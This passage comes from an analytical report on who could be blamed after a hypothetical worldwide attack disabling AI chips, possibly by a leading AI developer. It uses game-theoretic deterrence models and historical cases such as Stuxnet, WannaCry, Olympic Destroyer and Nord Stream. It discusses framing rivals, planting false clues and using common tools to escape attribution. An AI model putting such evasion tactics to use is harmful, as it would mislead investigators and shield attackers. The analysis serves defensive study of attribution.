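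The same thing happens in the table of seven explanations. Suppose A's leaders had said in public that someone ought to shut down the world's AI chips, and investigators had doubled A's prior to 10%, taking the extra five points from other attackers. After the outage, the probability that A was responsible would be 62%. The state programme's probability would fall from 27% to 19%, although nobody had learned anything about it. If the state programme were planning such an attack, it would have good reason to wait until A's leaders had made a statement like this.

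Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing, so this effect does not feed on itself until everybody attacks. Suspicion depends on how often attackers strike relative to each other, so if all of them doubled their attacks, none would gain any cover from the rest.

In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate another. Other things equal, the imitator prefers to copy an attacker who is aggressive and easy to detect, identify and imitate. Ease of identification helps because a defender who sees the marks of an easily identified attacker feels sure of having found the culprit. In the thought experiment, the developer with the best-known lead and the most outspoken leaders would be the most tempting to frame.

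### When better attribution helps and when it backfires

Baliga and colleagues find that whether better attribution deters attackers depends on which kind of error the defender reduces. Fewer false alarms always help, because each remaining alarm is more credible. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender correctly identifies the newly detected attackers, or if detection improves without affecting identification. But the defender does better to miss an attack than to notice it and suspect the wrong party. Noticing an attack without being able to attribute it makes the defender less certain about other cases, which protects other attackers.

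Better detection can backfire if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In the paper's example, Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who did it. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the other two thirds look Israeli. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, while another third look Israeli and the last third are unmistakably Saudi. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76% sure that Israel did it, just enough to retaliate. Given these risks of retaliation, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half.

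Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the third it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. An attack that looks Saudi is no longer good evidence against Saudi Arabia, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia now attacks at every opportunity. Since some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran also loses confidence in its evidence against Israel. In the new equilibrium, Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia always attack.

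Stronger proof can also lead to more attacks. In another example, the United States sees signs of an attack from North Korean servers and retaliates two times in three, even though the signs might be a false alarm. North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Koreans use, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find the code, but its absence makes the other signs less convincing, and the United States retaliates only one time in three. North Korea now takes a third of its opportunities to attack.

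The defender can reduce the problem by committing in advance to a policy on retaliation. Each attacker then attacks as often as it would without the commitment, or less often. The best policy can mean retaliating more after some signals and less after others. In one of the paper's examples, a defender that can't commit retaliates half the time after both strong and middling evidence, and the attacker always attacks. With commitment, the defender retaliates three times in four after strong evidence and never after middling evidence, and the attacker takes only a quarter of its opportunities. Because attacks are now rarer, middling evidence is more likely to be a false alarm.

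In the same model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal never weakens deterrence, but adding a weaker one can, because the defender may be tempted to use it whenever the evidence is doubtful. In an experiment reported in *Pick Your Poison*, Jardine and Porter asked participants to choose between possible responses to cyberattacks and found that uncertainty about the attacker reduced support for the more severe ones. A government 45% sure of A's guilt might therefore settle for sanctions or searches, which would make a war over a mistake less likely but would also give future attackers less to fear.

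### Applying the models to a one-off attack

Slides on the second model from the research company NSI (2019) list how strategy changes when weapons work only once as an open question. Baliga and colleagues study a single round with at most one attack, which is not an obstacle to using their model here. It is a bigger problem that, in equilibrium, the defender knows how likely each attacker is to strike and how often each kind of evidence follows. A cyber agency might estimate these rates from thousands of earlier intrusions, but no one has any record of attacks on the world's compute, so the defender would have to guess, as the investigators in the table did.

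In other ways a worldwide attack makes the model simpler. Nobody could miss it, and it would almost certainly not be an accident, so the only error left is the third kind, blaming the wrong party. The model's formula for the probability of guilt then reduces to the one at the start of this section, with each attacker's willingness to strike as the prior and the chance of the observed evidence as the likelihood. Attackers may still hide behind or imitate the prime suspect, but the findings about false alarms and missed attacks no longer matter, and the North Korean example doesn't carry over because it relies on false alarms.

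However, the model does not include capability. Every potential attacker can strike when its turn comes, and the authors leave uncertainty about attackers' capabilities to later research. One could add capability to the model by giving turns only to actors with the necessary ability. Each new actor that acquired the ability would then reduce suspicion of the others somewhat, even if it never used the ability, as long as investigators thought it might.

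Deterrence may also work poorly against this particular attacker. In the model, an attacker loses 1 unit of value from retaliation, so anyone who values the attack at more than 1 will go ahead even if punishment is certain. Someone who believed the attack would save humanity from extinction could easily value it that highly. Other restraints may matter more. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* identifies three that uncertain attribution does little to weaken: good defences, normative taboos, and entanglement, where an attack also hurts the attacker because their interests are tied to the victim's. Entanglement should be strong for an AI developer, whose own business would collapse if the world's AI hardware were disabled.

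Both models also clearly separate attackers from victims. After a worldwide outage, though, the governments investigating A would include a state whose own programme was 27% likely to be responsible. Baliga and colleagues speculate that where everyone can be both attacker and victim, mistaken retaliation could spread a conflict, or stop it if the party wrongly punished can't tell who struck it.

Foreign governments might not need to choose a single culprit. Blagden argues that an attack meant to change others' behaviour reveals what the attacker wants, even if the attacker stays hidden. He also argues that victims can threaten interests that several suspects share. Russia, for instance, could threaten something that all NATO members value without knowing which of them had attacked it. If A, B and the state programme were all in one country, a rival could add their probabilities and be 82%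 sure that the attack came from that country. Retaliation against the whole country would then probably reach the culprit, but Blagden concedes that innocent people would suffer too.

Lindsay's model fits the size of the attack better, since few targets could be worth more to their owners than the world's compute, and the victims would spend heavily to identify the attacker. But the model explains why such attacks are rare, and after an attack, deterrence has already failed. The attacker either didn't fear punishment or expected to stay hidden. A developer that alone had the capability could hardly expect to stay hidden, since it would know that suspicion would fall on it. It could wait until others had caught up and the probability assigned to it had dropped from 45% to 12.5%, but by then its rivals would have AI as powerful as its own, which the attack may have been meant to prevent.

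## Cyberattacks whose sophistication pointed to a state

Several real cyberattacks looked too skilful for criminals or activists, and investigators used that skill as evidence of who was responsible. In the best-known cases they concluded that it was a state, and later leaks and reporting supported that conclusion. But the attributions people now accept are often based more on the leaks than on analysis of the attack, so it matters what analysts knew at each stage.

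### Stuxnet

Security researchers found Stuxnet in mid-2010. That September Ralph Langner, a German expert on industrial control system security, wrote that the resources behind it seemed to point to a nation state. The attackers had used several "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers), stolen digital certificates and extensive inside knowledge of the equipment. Langner was right about the type of attacker, though he didn't name a country and was wrong about the target. In a passage he labelled completely speculative, he guessed that the target was Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr, but it was the enrichment plant at Natanz.

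Langner also expected forensic work to identify the attackers eventually. He thought they must have known this, so he concluded that they weren't afraid of going to jail. That makes sense for people working under a government's protection, but much less for a private team.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Stuxnet* (October 2010), gave reasons to suspect a government. A criminal gang would have saved its zero-days for separate attacks instead of using four in one, and it would have stolen something or demanded money. Still, he guessed that the worm's creators would "forever remain a mystery".

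Schneier distrusted the clues in the code because anyone could have planted them. Fitzgerald and Chien, of the security firm Symantec, had noticed the word "myrtus", Latin for myrtle, in a file path. Commentators connected it with the biblical Queen Esther, whose Hebrew name means myrtle. Schneier pointed out that someone might have planted the word to frame Israel, or Israel might have planted it to look framed. Detailed knowledge of an Iranian centrifuge plant is much harder to fake, since anyone trying to frame another state would need to have that knowledge.

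In a later post, Langner judged how hard it would have been to get each piece of knowledge used in the control-system code. One default password was already circulating among specialists, so it revealed little about the attackers. Other details of Siemens's products seemed almost impossible for an outsider to work out in a reasonable time on a normal budget. The programmers also knew the exact configuration of the plant, although they couldn't test their code there. Langner estimated that the control-system code alone took at least six people with years of experience. By the end of the year, Langner (2010) thought the requirements limited the search to "very few organizations in the world".

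The amount of programming narrowed the search less. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* estimates that a core team of five to ten people developed Stuxnet over six months. That is at most five person-years of work, which a successful criminal gang could pay for. A gang would have found it far harder to get secret details of the plant or build a working copy for tests. Ben Buchanan, who wrote the study of attribution with Thomas Rid, told the podcaster Adriene Lilly that the attackers reportedly built a replica and that the operation probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

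Langner then tried to choose among states by capability, comparing Israel with the six countries negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme. Israel had the best intelligence on Iran and good hackers, but he saw no sign of the necessary engineering skills. The United States had the hackers and the centrifuge expertise but not the knowledge of Siemens products. Germany had the engineers but only mediocre hackers. Langner said he knew too little about China, France and Britain to judge. Russia was the only country he assessed without mentioning a shortcoming, so this comparison alone might have made it the main suspect, although it had much less reason than Israel or the United States to damage Iran's centrifuges.

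Reporters soon supplied other evidence. In January 2011 the *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested Stuxnet on centrifuges like Iran's. It also reported that Siemens had worked with an American national laboratory in 2008 to look for weaknesses in its controllers, which may be how the United States got the knowledge Langner thought it lacked. That same month, Schneier's blog was still linking to a theory that China had made Stuxnet.

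Langner recalls that his March 2011 TED talk wasn't about attribution, but that the host asked him on stage whether Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was responsible for Stuxnet. He answered that Mossad was involved but that the leading source was the United States, according to DefenceTalk's *Computer security expert says US behind Stuxnet worm*. The press had been naming both countries for months by then, so his answer is poor evidence of what could have been inferred from only the capability the attack required.

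In June 2012, David Sanger of the *New York Times* published the most detailed account, which drew on interviews with officials and described Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli operation. Neither government has officially acknowledged it. Buchanan told Lilly that people had immediately guessed the United States or Israel, but the technical evidence wasn't enough to accuse a government. He considered Sanger's reporting the most credible attribution.

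Stuxnet's code also gave a clue about its developers' habits, because it checked carefully that it had reached the right target before doing any damage. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief quoted by Rid and Buchanan, thought it felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had written or governed it. If an attack on AI chips was designed with similar care to spare hospitals, investigators could at least ask which of their suspects would have taken that precaution.

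### Flame and Equation

Flame was an espionage program that researchers discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its developers had forged a digital certificate so that Flame could pass as an update from Microsoft. Such certificates depend on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. If two different files have the same fingerprint, someone can transfer a genuine signature from one to the other.

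In 2007, academic cryptographers published a way to produce such pairs for MD5, an old type of hash. Flame's developers would have needed only competence to copy it. But when Marc Stevens, one of those academics, examined the forged certificate, he found a variant of the technique that nobody had published, and he concluded that designing it had required world-class codebreakers. Very few people can do such work, and those at universities usually publish it, so a state codebreaking agency was the natural suspect.

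No one could tell from the mathematics which agency had built Flame. About three weeks after its discovery, the *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed Western officials, that the United States and Israel had developed it together.

In February 2015, the Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab exposed a group of hackers it named Equation. According to Buchanan's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (Belfer Center, 2017), the firm's analysts were most impressed by the group's ability to alter a hard drive's firmware, the built-in software that makes the drive work. Malicious code hidden there is almost impossible to detect, and it survives even if the owner wipes the drive.

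To do this, the group had obtained design information for drives from the world's 12 leading manufacturers. Researchers believe it used the technique only about five times, against carefully chosen victims. A criminal gang would have little reason to build such an expensive tool and hardly use it, but an intelligence agency might need it for a few exceptionally valuable targets.

Buchanan thinks Equation was quite likely part of the US National Security Agency (NSA), based on forensic traces and on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. For example, Ars Technica reported in March 2015 that the word "BACKSNARF" appeared in Equation's code and, as a project name, in an NSA document. The firmware suggested a wealthy state agency, but the documents linked the group to the NSA specifically.

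A leak was also decisive for *fast16*, older sabotage software that tampered with the results of high-precision engineering calculations. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) dates its main components to 2005, about five years before Stuxnet was discovered. Somebody had uploaded the software to a public malware database nearly a decade before that report, and almost no antivirus product recognised it. Its design and its programmers' old-fashioned habits suggested a well-funded, long-running programme.

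In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a list of instructions for NSA operators who came across other hackers' programs. For *fast16*, the instruction was "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the program was American or at least friendly, though the list doesn't name the program's author. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American.

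Analysts don't always have a leak to work from. Kaspersky and Symantec uncovered a toolkit called Project Sauron, whose operators used different servers and techniques for each target and avoided public detection for at least five years. In his Belfer Center paper, Buchanan cites it as an example of great sophistication but doesn't name a country behind it.

### What the cases have in common

Few organisations could have carried out these operations, and the most likely suspects had an obvious motive. Iran was the victim of Stuxnet and the main target of Flame, and Schneier thinks the attackers used *fast16* there too. The capability Stuxnet required ruled out amateurs, and motive then made Israel and the United States much better suspects than Russia or Germany. After a worldwide attack on AI hardware, investigators couldn't begin by asking who the victim's enemies were, because dozens of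 countries would be victims.

Identification also took time. Langner and his colleagues worked on Stuxnet for three years, and for months nobody wanted to believe that Iran's nuclear programme was the target. Sanger's account appeared about two years after Stuxnet was discovered. Officials talked about Flame within weeks of its discovery, but the earliest samples date from around 2008. Researchers took two decades to recognise *fast16*. Dead chips would attract attention much faster than secret espionage or wrong calculations, but working out how the attack was done could still take months. These cases therefore give little support to the claim that investigators would "soon" identify the author.

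The confirmations mostly came from people with access to a large bureaucracy's secrets: officials who talked to reporters, Snowden, and whoever supplied the Shadow Brokers. A small group inside an AI developer might leave no comparable documents, but it would also lack an agency's experience of keeping secrets.

These cases also don't give a success rate for inferring the attacker from the capability an attack required. People remember the cases that a leak confirmed. When analysts suspect a state and nobody ever confirms or refutes it, the suspicion can't be counted as a success or a failure of the method.

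### The dispute over sophistication

Guitton and Korzak argue in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* (2013) that a cyberattack's sophistication may not be enough to determine its origin. Other specialists have given several reasons for this view.

Attackers can buy some of what a sophisticated attack requires. In *Cyber Incidents and State Fingerprints*, Healey (2011) writes that hackers discover zero-days and sell them to one another, and that a state may use the same flaw as an individual hacker. He calls sophistication the trickiest sign of a state, because high school students have turned out to be behind incidents that supposedly only a state could have managed. He advises scepticism towards any attribution that relies on sophistication alone. He still considers Stuxnet an extreme case, because it took patience as well as skill and attacked something that nobody could sell.

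Attackers may also have spent more than the job required. Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) includes the argument that Stuxnet was clearly a state's work but that future attacks on industrial systems may not be. Stuxnet was unusually expensive because its makers imposed constraints on themselves, such as disguising the damage. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* also argues that attackers don't need a state's resources to cause physical damage through computers.

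If investigators of an attack on AI chips recovered the tools used, they could ask who was able to build them, even if a cheaper method would have worked. With only the dead chips, they would have to consider everyone who could have used the cheapest method. The attacker would also have no reason to pay for the kind of concealment that made Stuxnet expensive and revealed its makers' capability, since nobody could disguise a worldwide failure.

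Individuals and criminals eventually adopt the techniques that states invent, so a technique that points to a state in its first year may no longer do so a few years later. Herr and Armbrust, in *Milware Identification and Implications of State Authored Malicious Software*, propose an index for telling state-written code from other code, but they warn that states may be doing research and development for all malicious actors.

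Canfil (2016) argues in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that inferring the type of attacker from capability also overlooks states that outsource their attacks to private hackers. Governments do this so they can deny involvement, but the more they help the hackers, the easier they are to hold responsible. Hackers need a lot of help to attack a well-defended target, so a government may do better to attack it directly. Canfil concludes that outsourcing makes sense in fewer situations than people generally assume. It is most attractive where private hackers are skilled and sympathetic to the government, which then only has to refrain from prosecuting them.

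Canfil assumes that states are usually better at cyberattacks than private groups, so a government with its own experts rarely needs to outsource for skill. But if a leading AI developer's systems could do things that no intelligence agency could, a government might need the company for its ability as well as for deniability. Evidence of extraordinary capability would then point to the company without showing whether its government had asked for the attack.

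### Breaking sophistication into parts

Buchanan responds in the Belfer Center paper by defining sophistication more carefully. He objects to treating every successful attack as sophisticated, since basic methods often work and advanced ones sometimes fail. He borrows six technical components from David Aitel, a former NSA operator: where the attackers' tools come from, how they use them, how they communicate over networks, how much they test, how well their code survives attempts to remove it (persistence), and how well they keep their operations secret (operational security).

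Each component has a range. For persistence, code that installs itself like an ordinary application is at the low end, and code hidden in firmware is near the top. For operational security, Buchanan compares burglars who use the same method in every house with a crime syndicate that trains a new team for each bank. Police who catch the burglars once can connect them to other break-ins. The syndicate is harder to trace but costs far more to run, so a small group probably couldn't achieve this level of security.

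He adds three broader factors. Speed tends to indicate experience, because finding a way into a system and preparing the attack usually take much longer than doing the damage. Mistakes suggest inexperience. The attackers who wiped computers at the Sands casino company in 2014 understood its network poorly, which limited the damage. Scope is how ambitious the mission is. Disabling a power grid for a long time is far harder than briefly locking someone out of a computer.

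An attack on the world's AI hardware would rank extremely high for scope. Investigators might judge its speed by how close together in time the failures were, and its mistakes by which chips survived. They could assess the other components only if they recovered some of the attacker's tools or records. Calling the attack sophisticated might therefore mean little more than that its effect was large, which is the kind of judgement Buchanan warns against.

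Victims would also exaggerate the attack's sophistication to investigators. Buchanan explains that companies legally required to disclose a breach must give customers an explanation, and blaming a brilliant attacker is less embarrassing than admitting poor security. An insurance claim is also more credible if the company could not have prevented the loss. TalkTalk, a British telecommunications company, called a 2015 breach "sophisticated" although the attacker used an old, basic method.

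Security firms have an incentive to exaggerate because dramatic reports bring publicity. After Mandiant's successful 2013 report on the Chinese army's hackers, critics began to call the genre "Advanced Persistent Marketing". Buchanan considers much of this work rigorous, but he criticises firms that draw sweeping conclusions from little data. One such firm blamed Russia, not North Korea, for the attack on Sony Pictures.

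After a worldwide attack on AI chips, chip makers and cloud companies would have a much stronger incentive to insist that only a superhuman AI could have defeated their security, because they would face enormous compensation claims from their customers. Governments that believed them would suspect the leading AI developers more than the evidence justified.

### Why a capable attacker may use crude tools

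Buchanan distinguishes sophisticated actors from sophisticated operations. A capable state has good reasons to use the simplest tool that will work. Public tools are cheap, need little training, and make attribution harder, because investigators can't trace widely available code to one author. A state that uses them can also save its best techniques for targets that require them, as Equation did with its firmware tool. Using the same custom code everywhere is riskier, because investigators who discover it once can search for it elsewhere. Kaspersky did this after discovering Equation and found victims all over the world.

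Even the best-funded attackers have to limit their effort somewhere. Stuxnet's makers apparently put a lot of work into testing but less into operational security, and their relatively open code allowed outsiders to study it in detail. A single group can therefore produce an operation that looks expert in one respect and careless in another.

So an attack shows only the attacker's minimum capability. If, hypothetically, a capable state used crude tools in 70% of its attacks and criminals used them in all of theirs, finding crude tools would reduce the odds that the state was responsible rather than criminals by only 30%. The leading developers would therefore remain suspects even if engineers discovered that the attack had disabled the world's AI chips through a simple, widely known flaw.

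## Attacks in which the same reasoning misled investigators

Officials, companies and commentators have sometimes misjudged what an attack required or who could have carried it out. Their mistakes fall into four groups. Some attacks were easier than they looked. In others, someone other than the suspect had obtained the tools, an insider had used an institution's abilities without permission, or the attacker had planted evidence. The best-known cases are famous because the obvious suspicion was wrong, so they can't show how often inferring the attacker from the capability required fails.

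A broader collection of cases wouldn't easily give an error rate either. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, reviewed prominent cyberattacks chosen for their variety rather than to be representative. Investigators had no standard method for weighing evidence and no common measure of confidence, and in several cases they never published a conclusion.

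### Attacks that were easier than they looked

In February 1998, as the United States prepared for air strikes on Iraq, which had been obstructing UN weapons inspectors, intruders broke into unclassified computers at a series of American military bases. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen, and officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment of American forces.

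By the end of the month, the FBI had traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in California. In March, Israeli police arrested an 18-year-old, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been coaching them. The teenagers were able to break into so many military computers at once because the computers shared a known flaw in the Solaris operating system, which nobody had repaired even though a fix was available. Officials had assumed that only an organisation could carry out such an attack.

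The timing also misled investigators. Iraq had an obvious motive that month, and the route through the Gulf seemed to fit. Canfil warns that false accusations in cyberspace can lead to circular reasoning and self-reinforcing hostility between governments, and in 1998 the United States was already close to bombing Iraq.

In a Belfer Center paper, Buchanan uses the telecommunications company TalkTalk as an example of overstated sophistication. The company described a breach in August 2015 as "sophisticated and coordinated" and one in October as "significant and sustained". Buchanan reports that police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old.

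Britain's data protection regulator later found that the October attack had relied on SQL injection, an old technique in which someone enters database commands on a web page that should accept only ordinary text. TalkTalk had not installed a fix for the underlying software that had been available for more than three years, and the regulator fined it £400,000. The theft of about 157,000 customers' details was serious, but because the flaw had been left unfixed, it was weak evidence of the thieves' skill.

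### Tools that other people had obtained

On 21 October 2016, a flood of traffic overwhelmed Dyn, a company that ran part of the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. For hours, many people in the United States and Europe couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix or Reddit. The American presidential election was less than three weeks away, and some commentators suspected Russia.

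A month before the attack on Dyn, Schneier had written that somebody, probably a large state, was testing the defences of companies that keep the internet running. The attack seemed to fit that warning, but Schneier thought a government was probably not responsible for it. Within days James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that early signs pointed to a non-state actor.

The traffic that hit Dyn came from cameras, video recorders and home routers infected with Mirai, a program that logged in to them with factory-set passwords. Its creators had published the code about three weeks before the attack. Three Americans pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai, but prosecutors didn't accuse them of attacking Dyn. In 2020 another person, who had been a minor at the time of the attack, pleaded guilty to taking part in it. That person's group had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation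 network offline.

People who suspected a state had assumed that few others could direct so much traffic, which became much less plausible once anyone could download Mirai. The scale of the disruption was also weak evidence of the attackers' aims, since they had meant to interrupt video games but cut off much of the web.

WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. It spread using EternalBlue, a tool that the NSA had developed and the Shadow Brokers had published four weeks earlier. Vladimir Putin said American intelligence agencies were the original source. He was right about the tool, but by the end of the year the American and British governments had blamed North Korea for the attack.

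Few experts thought that the NSA had carried out the WannaCry attack itself, because they knew about the leak. Many suspected criminals, since the program asked for a ransom. WannaCry is therefore a weaker example of a mistaken accusation than Solar Sunrise, but investigators could easily have made one. If North Korea had stolen EternalBlue secretly and used it before anyone else knew about the theft, investigators reasoning from capability would have suspected the United States.

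In an earlier case on a smaller scale, Buckeye, a hacking group thought to be Chinese, began using a version of another NSA tool in March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec reported this in 2019, and its best guess was that Buckeye had copied the tool after the NSA used it in an attack. Until the Shadow Brokers published the tool, an analyst who recognised it would have had good reason to blame the NSA for Buckeye's intrusions.

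### An insider with a state's materials

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The letters began arriving shortly after the September 11 attacks, with notes that praised Allah and threatened America. The powder in some of them was very fine, and several experts thought only a state's weapons programme could have made it. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, publicly suggested that Iraq might have been involved. ABC News reported that the powder contained bentonite, an additive it linked to Iraq's programme, but further tests found none.

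The anthrax mailed in 2001 belonged to the Ames strain, which American laboratories used for research, so the FBI concentrated on people who worked in those laboratories. It spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher who was innocent and later won a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Genetic tests then led investigators to a flask at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The microbiologist Bruce Ivins was responsible for the flask, though more than a hundred other people may have had access to its contents.

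Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, having concluded that he had acted alone. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the science and reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but didn't prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

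The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time the attacker had needed. Preparing the powder might have taken two or three days, or several months. This is discouraging for attempts to identify an attacker from the capability required, because the investigators had some of the powder and years to study it.

If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, those who suspected a government laboratory were right about the kind of source, but they had the wrong country and wrongly assumed that a government had approved the attack. Even after investigators narrowed the search to American laboratories, they spent years pursuing the wrong man.

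### Planted evidence at the Winter Olympics

In February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, a cyberattack disrupted the Games' wireless network, website and ticketing. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, wiped data from the organisers' computers. A state seemed the likely culprit from the beginning, and this time the suspicion was correct, but it was hard to work out which state.

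Some of the code resembled that of Chinese hacking groups, but stronger evidence seemed to point to North Korea. Some Microsoft programming tools add a hidden record of the software used to build a program, and analysts at Kaspersky found that the record in the malware exactly matched one from Lazarus, a North Korean group. North Korea was also an obvious suspect in an attack on an event in South Korea, even though it had sent athletes.

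A Kaspersky analyst then compared the record with the rest of the program and found that they didn't match, because somebody had copied the record from an older Lazarus program. Later that month American officials told the *Washington Post* that Russian military intelligence was responsible, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its officers over this and other attacks. Russia had a motive, since the Olympic authorities had barred its national team for doping.

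The analysts who first suspected North Korea had assumed that such an obscure record was genuine. Forging it took far less ability than the attack, so even a state incapable of the attack might have managed the forgery. The false clue was credible because North Korea had hackers who could have done the damage.

### Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022, explosions on the Baltic seabed tore open three of the four Nord Stream pipes, which Russia had built to send gas to Germany. Many outsiders immediately suspected a state. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, considered non-state attackers highly unlikely because of the number of sites and the amount of explosive. In a report on SpaceWar, Lion Hirth, a professor of energy policy, inferred from the size of the event that a state was probably responsible, and a French military official remarked that the area was ideal for small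 submarines. Several NATO members hinted or said that they suspected Russia, according to The Maritime Executive, although the Russian government was the pipeline's majority owner.

A day after the explosions, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Der Tagesspiegel* (2022) relayed a German newspaper's report that official investigators were considering a wider list of suspects that included Russia, Ukraine and pro-Ukrainian forces. The report also said the attackers might have used divers or a submarine.

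Specialists continued to disagree about how hard the Nord Stream attack had been. In April 2023 the Swedish prosecutor Mats Ljungqvist said his "absolute main scenario" was that a state actor was responsible (Marine Technology News, *Swedish Prosecutor Believes State Actor Behind Nord Stream Pipeline Blasts*). He thought an independent group was unlikely, but said some specialised companies could in theory have done it. A few months later, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that some officials still believed only a state could have carried out such a complex operation, while others thought the pipes were shallow enough for non-state attackers to reach.

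#### The crew of the *Andromeda*

German investigators now say that only seven people carried out the Nord Stream attack: a skipper, an explosives expert, four deep-sea divers and a coordinator. According to their account, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out in a December ruling (BGH, 2025), the team sailed from the German island of Rügen in a rented yacht, the *Andromeda*, and placed four charges on the pipes, 70 to 80 metres down.

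The crew made some effort to hide. An intermediary rented the yacht for them and insisted on one without the usual tracking transmitter. When Polish border guards checked the crew in port, they showed forged Bulgarian identity cards. But investigators found traces of the same two military explosives at the blast sites and below deck on the yacht, particularly on a cabin table.

Investigators identified the alleged coordinator, a Ukrainian officer named Serhii Kuznietsov, through a false passport, not by inferring who had the capability to carry out the attack. A driver had taken members of the crew back to Ukraine, and Polish border records kept the details of a passport that one of them had shown. An expert compared its photograph with the one in Kuznietsov's real passport and was almost certain that they showed the same man.

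The BGH relied a little on capability to infer Kuznietsov's role. Investigators had no sign that he could dive, sail or handle explosives of that kind, as other crew members could. Since he was also an officer, the court inferred that he was probably in charge. This was much easier than finding who was behind a worldwide attack, because the judges already knew roughly who had been aboard and what jobs needed doing.

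#### Whether a state directed the attack

The BGH thought it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered and directed the attack. It relied on the type of explosive, the use of original identity documents with false personal details, the skill and training the operation required, and the apparently political aim of stopping Russian gas. Kuznietsov's lawyers had argued that he must have acted for a state and therefore had immunity, but they also disputed that the evidence implicated him. The judges agreed that he had probably acted for a state but held that immunity does not cover covert acts of violence that infringe another state's sovereignty.

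The ruling decided only whether Kuznietsov should stay in custody. *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors* (Ford, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged him in July 2026, accusing him and six accomplices of acting on the orders of Ukrainian state authorities. Kuznietsov denies involvement. Ukraine's prosecutor general has also denied any Ukrainian involvement and proposed a joint investigation with Germany, according to *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts* (Taha, 2026).

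The trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October, with hearings planned into February 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026). ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream* (2026) reports that the court refused to end the trial two weeks later. The judges rejected the defence's argument that Ukrainian secrecy law prevented Kuznietsov from speaking and that Germany could not convict a man who could not speak. No court has yet ruled on his guilt or on who gave the order.

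The same day, the court heard written statements from two of his former commanders. According to *Всплыла правда* (2026), a Financial Times report that a Russian state outlet translated, one stated that Kuznietsov had been under his direct orders until October 2022 and had never left his post without the commander-in-chief's permission. By these accounts, he was under military command at the time, but neither commander is reported to have said that anyone ordered him to attack the pipelines.

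A conviction might not establish where the order came from. The criminal lawyer Jens Ferner, in DW's *Germany* (2026), doubts that German courts can determine this without full access to intelligence, and some commentators still suspect a Russian false flag.

The people who suspected a state in 2022 may therefore have been right, and partly for the reasons that the BGH later gave. Their clearest mistake, if the prosecutors' account is correct, was to overestimate the equipment that the attack required. Seven people with the right training could do it from a rented sailing boat. An investigator who assumed that the attackers needed a submarine would have ruled out Ukraine, whose navy had none, and could have accused the wrong state.

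### Which mistakes could happen again

Someone who disabled nearly all of the world's AI chips could not have relied on careless owners, as TalkTalk's attackers did. Even WannaCry infected only around one in 5,000 of the world's Windows computers, mostly those whose owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. A teenager with an old trick might cause a frightening outage in many countries, but reaching almost every chip would be much harder unless the chips shared a flaw that even careful owners had missed.

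Such a flaw would repeat the mistake of Solar Sunrise on a much larger scale. The earlier example with seven explanations gives some idea of how much this matters. If investigators had thought before the outage that there was a one in ten chance that the necessary ability was as widespread as in the later version, when rivals had caught up, leading developer A's probability of guilt would be 36% instead of 45%. If they had thought the chance was one in two, A's probability would be 20% and the state programme would be the main suspect, at 35%.

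The attack should also make investigators less sure that it was difficult. On the same assumptions, the outage would raise the probability that the ability was widespread from 10% to 29%, because an attack is more likely when more people can carry it out. Investigators who kept their old estimate of the difficulty would be too confident that A was guilty.

Even the largest attack could be the work of a thief using a leading developer's AI. Mirai and EternalBlue were comparatively easy cases because everyone knew the code was public. Buckeye's secret use of an NSA tool is the more worrying precedent, because if investigators miss a thief, the most likely reason is that the owner doesn't know about the theft.

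The scale of the attack doesn't rule out an insider at an AI company either. The anthrax case suggests that investigators could find the right institution within months and still take years to decide who there was responsible.

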